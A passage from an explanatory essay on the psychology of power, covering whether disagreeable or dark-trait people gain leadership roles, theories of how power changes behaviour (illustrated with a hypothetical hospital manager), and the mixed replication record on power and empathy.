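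If this mechanism is right, disagreeable people should rise in places where a boss doesn't need willing allies. If b₂ fell to 0.05, perhaps because staff can't quit and nobody asks their opinion, the net effect would be 0.06 in favour of the disagreeable person. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the main result, because workplace behaviour could only be observed once people had jobs, and by then some already had power. They may have intimidated others because their power let them get away with it.

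Researchers ran a similar test inside a wholesale company based in central Europe that operates in more than 20 countries. Between 2017 and 2022, 1,774 employees filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and 343 of them later won a promotion. Agreeableness made no clear difference overall. The promoted employees were slightly calmer and more conscientious than the rest, but only conscientiousness still predicted promotion once the researchers controlled for age, gender and region. Extraversion didn't predict promotion, though it had in the American studies.

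The company's questionnaire also split each trait into narrower ones. Promoted employees had described themselves as less trusting and keener on recognition, which hints at darker personalities. But both differences faded with the same controls, and the researchers tested 24 narrow traits for several kinds of promotion, so a few were bound to look significant by chance. For promotions that didn't involve managing anyone, agreeable employees did slightly better after the controls.

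The researchers left out anyone who took the questionnaire after being promoted, so the new job can't have shaped the answers. But those who moved from junior to senior management already had some power when they answered, which could have changed them. Many employees also took the questionnaire as part of a programme for promising staff. The most abrasive people may not have been chosen for it, and those who were chosen had reason to present themselves well.

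### Do combative politicians do better?

According to Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson acknowledged that his findings don't apply directly to electoral politics, but he suspected that disagreeable politicians would struggle to keep their allies. The data from Belgium suggest the opposite.

Joly, Soroka and Loewen (2018), in *Nice guys finish last*, gave a short personality test to members of four Belgian parliaments in 2015, and 232 of them completed it. The researchers then looked up how well each politician had done. Elite posts included minister, party leader and speaker, and 53 of the 232 held one or had done so. Less agreeable politicians were more successful on all three measures:

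| Measure of success | Difference for each point lower in agreeableness (seven-point scale) | p-value | p-value with gender and education added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the party's votes in the district | 1.5 percentage points higher | .072 | .066 |
| Years in parliament | 1.1 years more | .031 | .038 |
| Elite post | Odds about 1.4 times as high | .074 | .238 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if agreeableness made no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below .05. Only the result for years in parliament meets that standard. The other two results are in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three measures were independent. They partly measure the same success, because popular politicians tend to last longer and become ministers.

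The vote result could also understate the advantage. Joly and colleagues compared politicians in similar positions on their party's list, and a high position brings votes. If being combative helps politicians get a high position, the comparison leaves out the votes they gain that way.

All three Belgian results could equally be explained by politicians' personalities changing in office. The politicians took the test after the 2014 election, and about two-thirds of them had been in parliament for more than a year. Long-serving members may be less agreeable because agreeable people leave, or because parliament makes people less agreeable. Former ministers may have become tougher while running a ministry. The test also had only two items on agreeableness, and one was about being critical and quarrelsome, which opposition politicians are more or less expected to be.

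Joly and colleagues suggest that party leaders see agreeable colleagues as docile, and that voters reward politicians who don't make concessions. They had no data on how the politicians behaved, so they couldn't test either idea.

Comparing winning and losing candidates tests voters' preferences more directly. *Politicians who win elections have subtle personality differences compared to their unsuccessful rivals* (Warren, 2019) describes a survey by Scott and Medeiros of candidates in the 2018 municipal elections in Ontario and British Columbia. Just under 1,200 replied, of whom 496 won. On a seven-point scale, winners scored 0.24 points lower than losers on openness to experience, the only trait that stood out. Any voter preference for disagreeable candidates was too small to detect. In the German state elections that Maier and colleagues studied, winners likewise scored no higher than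 losers on dark traits.

The Canadian candidates were more open to experience than the general public, but openness seemed to make them less likely to win. The same trait can therefore make people more likely to run and less likely to be elected. Some of the winners were presumably already in office, though, so having held power might partly explain the difference in openness. A seat on a local council also brings much less power than a Belgian ministry, so party leaders choosing ministers may look for something that local voters don't.

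### When do groups want a dominant leader?

A dominant leader intimidates his own side as well as its opponents, so people need a reason to want one. Conflict with another group is an obvious candidate. Let p be the chance of a serious conflict, G the extra benefit of having a forceful leader if it happens, and H the harm he does to his own group. Then the group is better off with him if:

$$pG > H$$

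An outside threat raises p, which may make even a bully worth tolerating. But leaders usually stay on after the threat has passed, when p has fallen but H hasn't. A dominant leader also has a reason to exaggerate threats, because his position depends on people believing in them.

Uncertainty could help dominant people in a different way. Landay and Harms suggest that the boldness that goes with psychopathy may let a leader make difficult decisions while others hesitate out of fear. Grijalva and colleagues describe a theory that people choose whoever best matches their mental picture of a leader, usually someone dominant, outgoing and self-assured. When nobody can tell which plan will work, followers have little else to judge by, and a narcissist who sounds certain may beat a more competent rival who admits doubts.

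Altschul describes parallels in other primates and in small human societies. High-ranking male chimpanzees are more likely to lead patrols of the group's territory, which sometimes end in fights with neighbouring males. But an alpha male may also lead his group to a feeding site because he can monopolise it, even when the group would eat better elsewhere. Egalitarian human societies shun, exile or even kill people who try to dominate the rest, though they may have used some dominant individuals to enforce the rules. So not all societies favour dominant leaders, and whether they do may depend on whom the leaders use their dominance against.

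None of this research directly tests whether conflict or uncertainty changes the kind of leader people choose. The closest evidence is Anderson and colleagues' finding that disagreeable people had no clear advantage in combative organisations. But that conflict was among colleagues, and people may want a combative leader to represent them against outsiders even if they wouldn't want to work with one.

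### How small advantages add up

Even a slight preference for dark traits in choosing leaders can greatly increase the share of leaders with extreme personalities. Suppose scores on a dark trait follow a bell curve, and call a person extreme if they score more than 2 standard deviations above average, as about 2.3% of people do. Now suppose that selection raises the average among leaders by 0.3 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call a small shift. The cut-off is then only 1.7 standard deviations above the leaders' average, and about 4.5% of leaders are extreme, nearly double the share in the general population.

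A shift of 0.3 is not far-fetched for narcissism. If posts go to the 10% who come across most strongly as leaders, a correlation of .16 produces a shift of about 0.28. And people near the top have often been through several rounds of selection. If each of k rounds adds 0.3 and the spread of scores stays the same, the share of extreme scorers is:

$$\text{share} = 1 - \Phi(2 - 0.3k)$$

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x. Two rounds give about 8.1% and three give about 13.6%, six times the share in the general population. Even then, 86% of leaders would fall below the cut-off.

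This calculation is an illustration and doesn't estimate how many leaders are extreme. It assumes that the spread of scores doesn't change, which is reasonable at least for narcissism, since Grijalva and colleagues found that leaders' scores varied almost as much as those in a general reference group. It also assumes that every round adds the same amount, which is much less safe. Narcissists seem to lose much of their advantage once people know them, and at the wholesale company personality made less difference to senior promotions than to junior ones.

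*When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* (Hafeez and Qadeer, 2026) cites research by Babiak and colleagues in which 5.9% of a corporate sample were psychopaths, compared with 1.2% of a community sample. If psychopathy scores followed a bell curve, the corporate average would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations above the community average to produce that gap. The weak correlation between psychopathy and becoming a leader would normally produce a much smaller difference. The 0.7 is a rough estimate, because most people score near the bottom of the scale, but the 5.9% should still be checked in other companies.

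Anderson and colleagues' result therefore looks less reassuring. If one person in ten gets a powerful job, the share of extreme scorers would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7% under their main estimate for disagreeableness, but to 4.0% at the top of their confidence interval. Their first study rules out a large advantage for disagreeable people, but not one that would noticeably increase the number of very disagreeable bosses.

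## How is power supposed to change a person?

According to most psychological theories of power, people who gain it behave differently at first because they feel better, fear less, need other people less and hear less criticism, rather than because their character has changed. Some of these changes should disappear when they step down, while others could become habits.

A hypothetical example makes the theories easier to compare. In January, a hospital promotes Ruth, one of its eight buyers, to head of the purchasing team. She now sets her former colleagues' bonuses and chooses which suppliers get contracts. She is conscientious, competitive and about as kind as most people, and she intends to be a fair boss.

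### More rewards and fewer threats

The most influential account is the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson set out in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). Power brings rewards and freedom, and fewer people can punish those who hold it. According to the theory, this makes powerful people happier, more alert to opportunities, less careful in their thinking and less restrained, while people without power are more alert to threats and hold back more.

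Within weeks of her promotion, Ruth is more cheerful and makes decisions faster. She also interrupts people, and she makes fun of a colleague with a joke she would have kept to herself in December. She wishes him no more harm than she did then, but he can no longer make trouble for her.

The theory predicts that people with power will be happier and bolder than others. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found the predicted links. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to reduced inhibition, and it was linked to behaviour mainly through people's feelings. In studies that measured power and mood at the same time, however, the link may exist because cheerful people were more likely to gain power.

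Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine and says it magnifies a person's existing tendencies. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) cites as evidence that power is associated with more helping as well as more aggression and sexual harassment. But these averages don't show that power magnifies existing tendencies, because they would look the same if power made everybody slightly more helpful and slightly more aggressive.

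A smaller meta-analysis of 245 samples, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), complicates the theory. It found that people who held power tended to feel powerful, and those who felt powerful tended to act more boldly and with less inhibition. But holding power was also directly linked to more inhibited behaviour, perhaps because real positions bring scrutiny and responsibility. If so, experiments that only make people feel powerful leave out pressures that restrain real managers.

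### Concentrating on the goal at hand

According to Ana Guinote's situated focus theory, power frees people to concentrate on their foremost goal and neglect the rest. Their conduct therefore depends on where that goal comes from, which might be their lasting values, their job or their current situation. This resembles the amplification account, except that here power amplifies passing goals as well as lasting dispositions.

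In March, the finance director asks Ruth to cut costs by 8%. She pursues the target single-mindedly, switching to cheaper surgical gloves and dismissing nurses' complaints that the gloves tear. If he had asked her to reduce complaints from nurses instead, she would have pursued that just as hard and treated the nurses much better.

Keltner and colleagues expected power to make a person's social behaviour more consistent, while Guinote expects power to make it vary more between situations. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants thought about either a working day or a day of leisure, then read information about both work and social life. Participants with power paid more attention than those without it to whichever kind of information matched the day they had thought about.

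Guinote also disputes that powerful people mainly chase pleasure. When they could choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, they tended to wait, which is hard to reconcile with a theory of impulsive reward-seeking. Later evidence on mood fits that theory better. In 2017 Guinote considered the evidence linking power to positive feelings mixed, but Sabey and colleagues' much larger review later found that feelings mattered more than thinking.

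A theory that allows for both selfish and generous conduct is hard to refute unless researchers specify people's goals in advance. It would fail if experimenters gave people a clear goal and those with power pursued it no harder than anyone else.

### Needing people less

Sociologists often define one person's power over another as the other's dependence on them:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

Here P is A's power over B, and D is B's dependence on A. Ruth's buyers depend on her for bonuses and references, but she could replace most of them within a few months. Magee and Smith argue in *The social distance theory of power* that this imbalance makes the more powerful person feel more distant. She becomes harder to influence and less responsive to what others think and feel. Distance also makes her think more abstractly, so she focuses more on whether a plan is desirable than on whether it is feasible.

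In May, Ruth draws up a new rota without asking the buyers. It looks fair, but two buyers can no longer collect their children from school. She may have assumed that they would like it because she did. *The Presumptuous Power Holder*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Overbeck and Droutman on this habit of using one's own attitudes to judge what others want. They expected the habit to be stronger in people with power.

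Suppose one buyer is the only person who understands the contracts database. Ruth needs him about as much as he needs her, so the theory predicts that she will listen to him while ignoring his colleagues. If she is equally inattentive to all of them, a general change in mood or restraint would be a better explanation. She might also be busy. As Guinote recounts, Susan Fiske suggested in 1993 that people in power pay less attention to others partly because they are overloaded. In that case, hiring Ruth an assistant should help, even though her staff would depend on her as much as before. These theories can't settle whether power actually reduces empathy.

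### Taking credit for other people's work

The psychologist David Kipnis, who ran an early experiment on managers' power over pay, proposed that controlling staff changes how managers see them. Managers who can reward and punish tend to rely on those powers. When the staff then work well, the managers credit their own orders and incentives instead of the workers' ability or effort. They come to look down on the staff, keep their distance and feel entitled to more for themselves.

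*From power to action* (Galinsky et al., 2003) cites Kipnis's finding that people with power explain events in self-serving ways, and a later finding by Georgesen and Harris that they belittle subordinates. Sturm and Antonakis cite Kipnis on entitlement, but add that the consequences of power aren't always negative.

Ruth introduces a bonus for buyers who negotiate discounts. By August the team has met its savings target, and she tells the finance director that the bonus was responsible. She may be right. But she can't tell which buyers would have bargained hard without it, so she has lost the evidence that might have made her respect them.

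Kipnis therefore blames the use of control more than rank itself. A manager who relies on persuasion should keep a higher opinion of her staff than a manager of the same rank who relies on control. His account would be wrong if both became equally contemptuous, or if the contempt came before the controlling behaviour.

### Moral self-licensing

Moral self-licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel entitled to do something bad. Suppose a manager spends a month fighting for better pay for her team, then accepts an expensive dinner from a supplier. She would have refused it earlier in the year, but now she feels that nobody could question her integrity.

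Rock (2013), in *New Insights into Corruption*, proposed that if power directs people's attention towards rewards and successes, it may also make them think more about the good they should do than about the wrongs they should avoid. They would then give themselves credit for good intentions and use it to excuse misconduct. Alternatively, they might give too little weight to their misconduct without feeling especially virtuous.

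Rock tested both possibilities in three studies that used power priming. He found suggestive evidence that people with power neglect wrongdoing, but no support for licensing, the idea that they feel more virtuous and therefore entitled to misbehave. Recalling an experience of power for a few minutes may not be enough to make anyone feel virtuous, so licensing could still affect managers who have years of good deeds behind them. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether misconduct is more common after good deeds, as licensing predicts.

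### Losing honest feedback

By October, nobody tells Ruth about the gloves any more. The nurses have given up, and her buyers have noticed that people who don't raise problems get larger bonuses. She concludes that the problem has gone away. A decent person can do a lot of harm this way without any change in her values, because she is acting on bad information.

*On power and its corrupting effects* argues that flattery and fear of retaliation also give leaders a false sense of superiority. Eventually they take a joke they once found harmless as an insult, and disagreement as a threat. Guinote also reports that powerful people take less advice, so Ruth would probably hear less criticism and use less of what she heard.

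The best evidence comes from an experiment by Oc and colleagues that Guinote summarises. Participants repeatedly divided resources between themselves and others, and those with more power favoured themselves more. The divisions became fairer when recipients gave candid feedback and more selfish when recipients were compliant. This explanation would be much weaker if, outside the laboratory, leaders who regularly heard candid criticism behaved as badly as flattered ones.

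Leaders may also overestimate how loyal people are to them. *Notes on the psychology of power* quotes the abstract of a paper on five studies of these "illusions of alliance". Powerful people were more prone to them, and those who had them were more often left out of alliances and lost their power. Leaders with the strongest illusions may therefore be missing from studies of people still in power.

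### The evolutionary argument

The theories so far explain how power might change someone, but not why people would respond this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human rationality, proposed an evolutionary answer in 2008 and restated it in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In his account, people can seek power sincerely believing that they are morally better than the current rulers, and then be corrupted by it without ever having planned to be, because they inherited the tendency from ancestors who behaved the same way and left more descendants.

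Suppose an ancestor wants to replace his tribe's chief. If he says he wants more wives and more meat for his children, nobody will support him. He could lie, but he might give himself away. A man who truly believes he will rule for everyone's benefit is more convincing. If he later finds that he enjoys power and feels he deserves some reward for his trouble, he may have more surviving children than a chief who keeps his promises.

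Let s be the chance that a sincere candidate gains power, and l the chance for one who is lying about his plans. Let B be the number of extra descendants a leader gets by exploiting his position, C the number he can expect to lose through the group's retaliation, and F the number of extra descendants he would get by ruling fairly. The tendency to be sincere first and exploit others later does better than lying or ruling fairly only if:

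$$s > l \quad \text{and} \quad B - C > F$$

The first condition says that sincerity wins more support than lying, and the second that exploitation pays even after any punishment. (If exploitation didn't pay at all, B − C would be negative and the comparison with liars would no longer matter.)

Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, give reasons to doubt the second condition. They argue that early humans could ally against a bad leader and damage his reputation through gossip, so power tended to go to people who served the group. Altschul's review noted that some egalitarian societies exile or kill people who try to dominate the rest. If most of our ancestors lived in such groups, C may have been very high. A tendency to exploit others only when it was safe could still have spread, but then the argument, like several of the other theories,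 predicts that people behave worse when nobody can hold them to account.

Yudkowsky's version makes more distinctive predictions. It predicts that future abusers will be sincere before they gain power, so asking candidates about their intentions wouldn't identify them. It also predicts that they will tend to abuse power to get whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, such as access to sexual partners and advantages for their children. The approach-inhibition theory predicts a broader interest in rewards, including those unrelated to reproduction.

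The evidence doesn't separate these explanations. Guinote cites studies that link power to infidelity and to perceiving more sexual interest from others, but either lower inhibition or greater opportunity could produce these results. In another study, five-year-olds with high rank gave fewer stickers to a child in need, even when the researchers had assigned the ranks. The effect evidently doesn't require an adult career, though five-year-olds have already had plenty of time to learn from others.

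A better test would ask people to predict, with money at stake, how fairly they would use power. Researchers would then randomly give some of them real power and see whether those who had sincerely promised to be fair broke their word. Most importantly, they would compare favours for relatives or potential partners with equally valuable rewards of other kinds. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The evolutionary argument could therefore explain corruption if power does corrupt, but it adds little evidence that power corrupts.

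### What would fade and what could last?

If the hospital abolishes Ruth's post the following January and she goes back to being a buyer, some of her behaviour should change immediately. The theories predict less about what would persist, so the right-hand column below is mostly inference.

| Mechanism | Should end with the post | Could last |
|---|---|---|
| More reward, less threat | Boldness and good mood | A habit of acting without checking |
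| Focus on goals | Single-minded pursuit of the job's targets | Values absorbed from the job |
| Less dependence | Feeling distant from colleagues | Less practice at understanding them |
| Taking credit | The chance to claim others' work | A low opinion of their ability |
| Self-licensing | Excuses based on service as a manager | A habit of excusing herself |
| Lost feedback | Flattery and silence | Beliefs that nobody challenged |

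A simple model shows how a temporary effect could gradually become permanent. Suppose power immediately raises a person's callous conduct by s points, and a fraction h of that increase hardens into habit each month. After n months in power:

$$\text{increase while in power} = s + hsn, \qquad \text{increase after leaving} = hsn$$

If s is 5 points and h is 0.02, someone who leaves after a year is still 1.2 points more callous than before they had power, and someone who leaves after ten years is 12 points more callous. Real habits would presumably level off, and some would fade. But the model shows why an hour-long laboratory study could detect the immediate effect and miss the lasting one. Studying people who are still in power isn't enough to separate the two effects either, because their conduct reflects both.

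Some biological changes seem to follow rank. Guinote describes a study of monkeys that had similar dopamine levels when they lived alone. After they formed a hierarchy in groups, the dominant ones had higher levels. In humans, testosterone tends to rise when people gain power or status and fall when they lose it. These findings suggest part of the response to power is reversible.

But losing power may have its own effects. *On power and its corrupting effects* cites research in which animals forced down in rank showed signs of depression, which disappeared when they regained their rank. Guinote reports that people who feel their power is under threat assert it more harshly. Ruth might therefore behave worst in December, when she hears that her post is at risk, and improve once she has lost it.

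Long experience of power does not necessarily make people worse. Weick et al. (2018) cite research suggesting that power may reduce vengefulness in people who are used to it. But Guinote cites evidence that people identify more with their roles the more power they have, which could make the habits of the job harder to drop. The idea of "hubris syndrome" is that years in high office produce extreme overconfidence. Researchers running panel studies would have to keep measuring people after they leave power to find out how much of the change lasts.

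## Does power reduce empathy and perspective-taking?

Reminding people of a time when they had power doesn't seem to make them worse at seeing another person's viewpoint, although a well-known set of experiments once suggested that it did. Studies conflict on whether power makes people worse at reading emotions. The evidence is better that people who feel powerful are less moved by a stranger's distress, but it comes mainly from a study that can't show whether power caused this.

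### Three meanings of empathy

People use the word "empathy" for at least three capacities. Suppose one of Ruth's buyers at the hospital learns that his mother is dying. He tells one colleague, who tells Ruth. If Ruth can see things from his viewpoint, she will remember that he doesn't know she knows. If she reads emotions accurately, she will notice when he is close to tears in a meeting. And if she cares about his distress, noticing it will upset her or make her want to help.

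Someone can have one of these capacities without the others. A skilled swindler knows what his victims believe and can tell when they are getting nervous, but feels nothing for them. *Seeing Their Side Versus Feeling Their Pain*, a meta-analysis of 304 samples, also treats perspective-taking and concern for others as distinct, and estimates their workplace effects separately.

If power made managers misjudge what their staff know or feel, institutions could help by giving managers better information. This would help much less if managers already understood their staff but didn't care.

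### The forehead and the restaurant

Galinsky, Magee and colleagues ran four experiments and a correlational study for *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006). In the first experiment, they primed people with high or low power and asked them to draw a capital E on their foreheads. People primed with high power were more likely to draw the E so that it looked right from their own side but backwards to anyone facing them.

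This task measures whether people consider another viewpoint without being asked to. Most people could presumably draw a readable E if someone needed to read it. Even a reliable effect would therefore show only that people who feel powerful don't bother to take the other viewpoint, though they might still be able to. The effect could also reflect self-consciousness, since people who have just been thinking about being under someone else's control may be more aware of how they look.

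The next experiment tested whether power affects how well people account for what others know. Forty-two undergraduates wrote about a time when they had power over others or a time when someone had power over them. After two unrelated tasks, they imagined having a poor experience with a colleague at a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous." The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was.

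Students who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the others (d = 0.77). The first group seemed more likely to forget that the friend lacked their inside knowledge. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power leads people to rely too heavily on their own vantage point.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, about seventy times as many as the original. The participants were students at twenty institutions in the United States and Canada, plus an online sample. Galinsky and one of his co-authors advised on the design. People who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.75, and the others gave 3.80.

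That difference is a d of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10, or to 0.11 if the result is calculated as a meta-analysis of the separate sites. The original experiment's interval, 0.12 to 1.41, doesn't overlap with either. Only about one site in twenty found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, which could easily happen by chance.

On average, the students primed with power in 2006 gave almost the same ratings as both groups in the repeat, so the original difference came from the students who had written about lacking power. Because the original experiment had no neutral group, its result could have meant that recalling powerlessness makes people more careful about what others know, and that recalling power has no effect.

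An experiment with 42 people was also bound to exaggerate any modest effect it detected. With 21 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is above about 0.62. If the true d were 0.2, fewer than one such experiment in ten would detect the effect, and the estimates from those that did would be at least three times too large.

There is little sign that the repeat failed because participants weren't paying attention. They showed a strong Stroop effect (d = 0.88), meaning they were slower to identify the colour of a word like "red" when it appeared in blue. The difference between the groups was also no larger among people who wrote longer accounts of having or lacking power, and so presumably thought about it harder. Participants did several unrelated tasks in one session, which may have weakened the priming, but many psychologists doubt that this kind of priming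 has much effect on behaviour even in ideal conditions.

The evidence on the forehead task is less decisive. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran online versions with American and British participants. Only the online American sample leaned in the predicted direction. Overall, they found an odds ratio of 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in two groups who draw the E from their own side, the odds ratio is:

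$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

The interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean that the groups don't differ, but it is also compatible with a fairly large effect. Suppose that 20% of people primed with low power draw the E from their own side. If p₁ is the high-power group, the interval is compatible with 12% to 25% of that group doing so. The abstract doesn't specify which group is p₁, and if it is the low-power group, the range is 16% to 31%. The study therefore can't rule out a rise from 20% to 31%, which would be worth knowing about.

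### Reading other people's emotions

In another of the 2006 experiments, people primed with power were less accurate than a control group at identifying the emotions others were expressing. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists only the repeat of the restaurant experiment, so this result may never have had a comparable test. Some later researchers also found that people with power were worse at judging emotion from tone of voice.

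Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, however, reported in 2009 that giving people power made them more sensitive to others. Overall, the findings are mixed, possibly because the tests require different skills and power affects only some of them. Some tests require people to work out what someone is thinking, while others may depend more on automatically mirroring facial expressions.

Researchers can test how accurately people read others by showing everyone the same photographs or recordings, or by asking them to judge someone they have just met. The first method makes scores comparable, but participants have little reason to care about their answers. In a real conversation, accuracy also depends on how openly the other person shows their feelings. Staff may hide theirs from a boss, who would then seem worse at reading people even if her ability hadn't changed.

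### Listening to a stranger's suffering

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, used real conversations and measured both accuracy and caring. They paired 118 undergraduates with strangers of the same sex and seated them about two feet apart. Each student spent about five minutes telling the other about something from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. The most common subjects were death and serious illness, followed by conflict with a partner or other loved one.

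Before the conversations, the researchers measured the students' sense of power by asking how much they agreed with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". They didn't give anyone power. After each conversation, both students rated how distressed they had felt. The listener also rated their own compassion and guessed how distressed the speaker had been.

Students with a low sense of power felt more distress and more compassion when their partner was more distressed. Among those with a high sense of power, neither feeling clearly rose. For compassion, the published coefficients imply approximately:

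$$\text{response to partner's distress} = 0.06 - 0.25P$$

Among listeners whose sense of power was one standard deviation below average, compassion rose by 0.31 standard deviations for each standard deviation of distress in the speaker. Among those one standard deviation above average, it fell by 0.19, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so there is no good evidence that listeners who felt powerful had less compassion the more the speaker suffered. Overall, the change in compassion per standard deviation of distress was 0.25 lower for each additional standard deviation in the listener's sense of power. This estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.44.

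The stories told to powerful listeners were, if anything, more intense than those told to less powerful listeners, according to two people who rated recordings of the conversations without knowing the hypotheses.

Electrodes on the students' chests recorded their heart rate, a measure that didn't depend on self-report. Heart rate rises and falls slightly with breathing, and this variation tends to increase when people are calming themselves. In powerful listeners, it increased along with the speaker's distress. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that these listeners were dampening their own reactions, though they call this interpretation speculative. If they are right, a powerful listener who looks unmoved may have started to react and then suppressed the reaction.

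### Were powerful listeners unable to tell, or unwilling to connect?

Van Kleef and colleagues considered three reasons why powerful listeners might respond less to a speaker's distress: they were in a better mood to begin with, they failed to notice the distress, or they were less interested in connecting with the speaker.

Powerful listeners started out happier, but adjusting for this didn't weaken the results. They also seemed to judge distress about as accurately as less powerful listeners did. Their guesses correlated .22 with the speakers' own ratings, compared with .24 for the less powerful group. Both correlations are low, so neither group was very good at telling how a stranger felt.

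The researchers infer that powerful people perceive distress but don't respond to it, but their figures don't firmly support this. The effect of power on how closely listeners' guesses tracked the speaker's distress was −.14 (95% interval about −.33 to .05), which was not statistically significant. The effect on how much distress the listeners felt was −.20, which was only just significant. Because these estimates are close and the first is imprecise, the study can't rule out that power goes with a loss of accuracy nearly as large as the loss of feeling.

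The results fit the third explanation best. Powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know their partner, and once the researchers controlled for this interest, less powerful listeners no longer felt worse when their partner did. But the students reported their interest after the conversations. Someone who has just been moved by a stranger's story will probably want to know them better, so feeling little compassion could have caused the lack of interest, rather than the other way around.

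Other research suggests that people with power notice others' emotions and choose whether to act on them. Van Kleef and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which negotiators with little power conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, while those with more power made the same demands of both. The more powerful negotiators may have missed the anger, or they may have noticed it but had less reason to give in because they needed the deal less. Van Kleef and colleagues also cite evidence that powerful people in a conflict respond to an opponent's emotions when doing so furthers their own goals. Guinote's theory that power focuses attention on the current goal would predict this. For example, a manager may read the emotions of a valued employee very well when she is trying to keep him, but miss the same signs in someone she could easily replace.

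### Did power make them less compassionate?

Van Kleef and colleagues measured the students' sense of power rather than assigning it, so the link could have several explanations. One of their statements, "Even when I try, I am not able to get my way" (scored in reverse), closely resembles the statement about getting one's way that Kim and Guinote used to measure dominance. Van Kleef and colleagues may therefore have compared dominant students with less dominant ones, whatever power either group had.

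Low compassion could also lead to power, as the selection account proposes. Van Kleef and colleagues point out that sadness makes people look weak and incompetent, so those who are less upset by other people's suffering may find it easier to gain and keep rank. They acknowledge that only random assignment could settle the direction of causation.

Van Kleef and colleagues also mention a more innocent possibility, that powerful people already have enough friends and don't need new ones. If so, powerful people might be unmoved by a stranger but just as caring as anyone else towards their families. The researchers expect powerful people's close relationships to suffer, but their study included only strangers. Partners and friends already have the interest in each other that the powerful listeners lacked.

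Anderson, Keltner and John found in 2003 that the emotional reactions of people who know each other become more alike over time, and that the person with less power does more of the adjusting. This fits the idea that powerful people respond less to those around them. But people can care about someone without sharing their reactions, as when a husband stays calm while his wife panics and still drives her to the hospital.

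*Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (Luo and Schnall, 2023) reported that powerful participants in five studies were less empathetic towards other people's pain. It also reported that the effect depended on participants' traits, as the amplification account would predict. The conference abstract doesn't give sample sizes or effect sizes, or say which traits mattered or whether power was randomly assigned, so it adds only modestly to the evidence.

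Sabey and colleagues' very large 2025 meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either. They tested eight outcomes that the approach-inhibition theory predicts, but empathy wasn't one of them, and powerful people could be happier and bolder without caring any less about others.

### What motor resonance can show

*Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) examines whether power affects motor resonance. In motor resonance, watching someone else move increases activity in some of the brain networks the observer would use to make the same movement. To measure it, researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement, which makes a hand muscle twitch, and record the size of the twitch. If the twitch is larger when someone watches a hand move than when they watch no movement, their motor system is responding to what they see.

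Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi randomly assigned people to write about having power over someone, about someone having power over them, or about the previous day. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. Those who had recalled having power showed less motor resonance than those who had recalled lacking it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* presented this as evidence that feeling powerful can "impede the brain's empathic functioning".

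That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which measured how strongly people's motor systems responded to a hand squeezing a ball. The hand wasn't suffering, and participants didn't have to work out what its owner thought or felt. To connect the response to empathy, researchers need separate evidence that people with stronger motor resonance understand others better or care about them more.

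There is a little evidence of this kind. *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans* describes an experiment in which 35 people watched various hand movements. They showed motor resonance when the hand reached out to grasp another person, and those with more resonance scored higher on emotional empathy. Because the sample was so small, the published correlation may well be too high.

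The same experiment found no motor resonance when people watched a hand grasp an object. Squeezing a ball looks more like grasping an object than like reaching for a person, so the resonance that changed with power may not be the kind that correlated with empathy.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of the 2014 experiment, but two related studies had conflicting results. *How Do Motivational States Influence Motor Resonance?*, a later paper co-written by Obhi, reports a study of Instagram users. Users who followed more accounts than followed them showed more motor resonance than users for whom the reverse was true. This fits the idea that power reduces resonance, but having followers is a very weak form of power, if it is power at all. The users also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and people who are more interested in others may follow more accounts.

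*Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* reports five experiments on a related tendency, which is that people find it easier to move a finger when they see someone else make the same movement than when they see a different one. Three experiments varied the social status of the person on the screen, and two varied how powerful the participants felt. Neither status nor power had a detectable effect on imitation, and in all five experiments the statistical tests favoured no effect over the predicted one.

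These experiments measured how people moved rather than how excitable their motor systems were, so they aren't a failed replication. *Behavioral and TMS Markers of Action Observation Might Reflect Distinct Neuronal Processes* (Hétu, Taschereau-Dumouchel et al., 2016) raises the possibility that the two measures depend on different processes. But if feeling powerful broadly reduced people's responses to others, a weaker tendency to imitate should have been one of the easier effects to detect.

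### How much does each capacity change?

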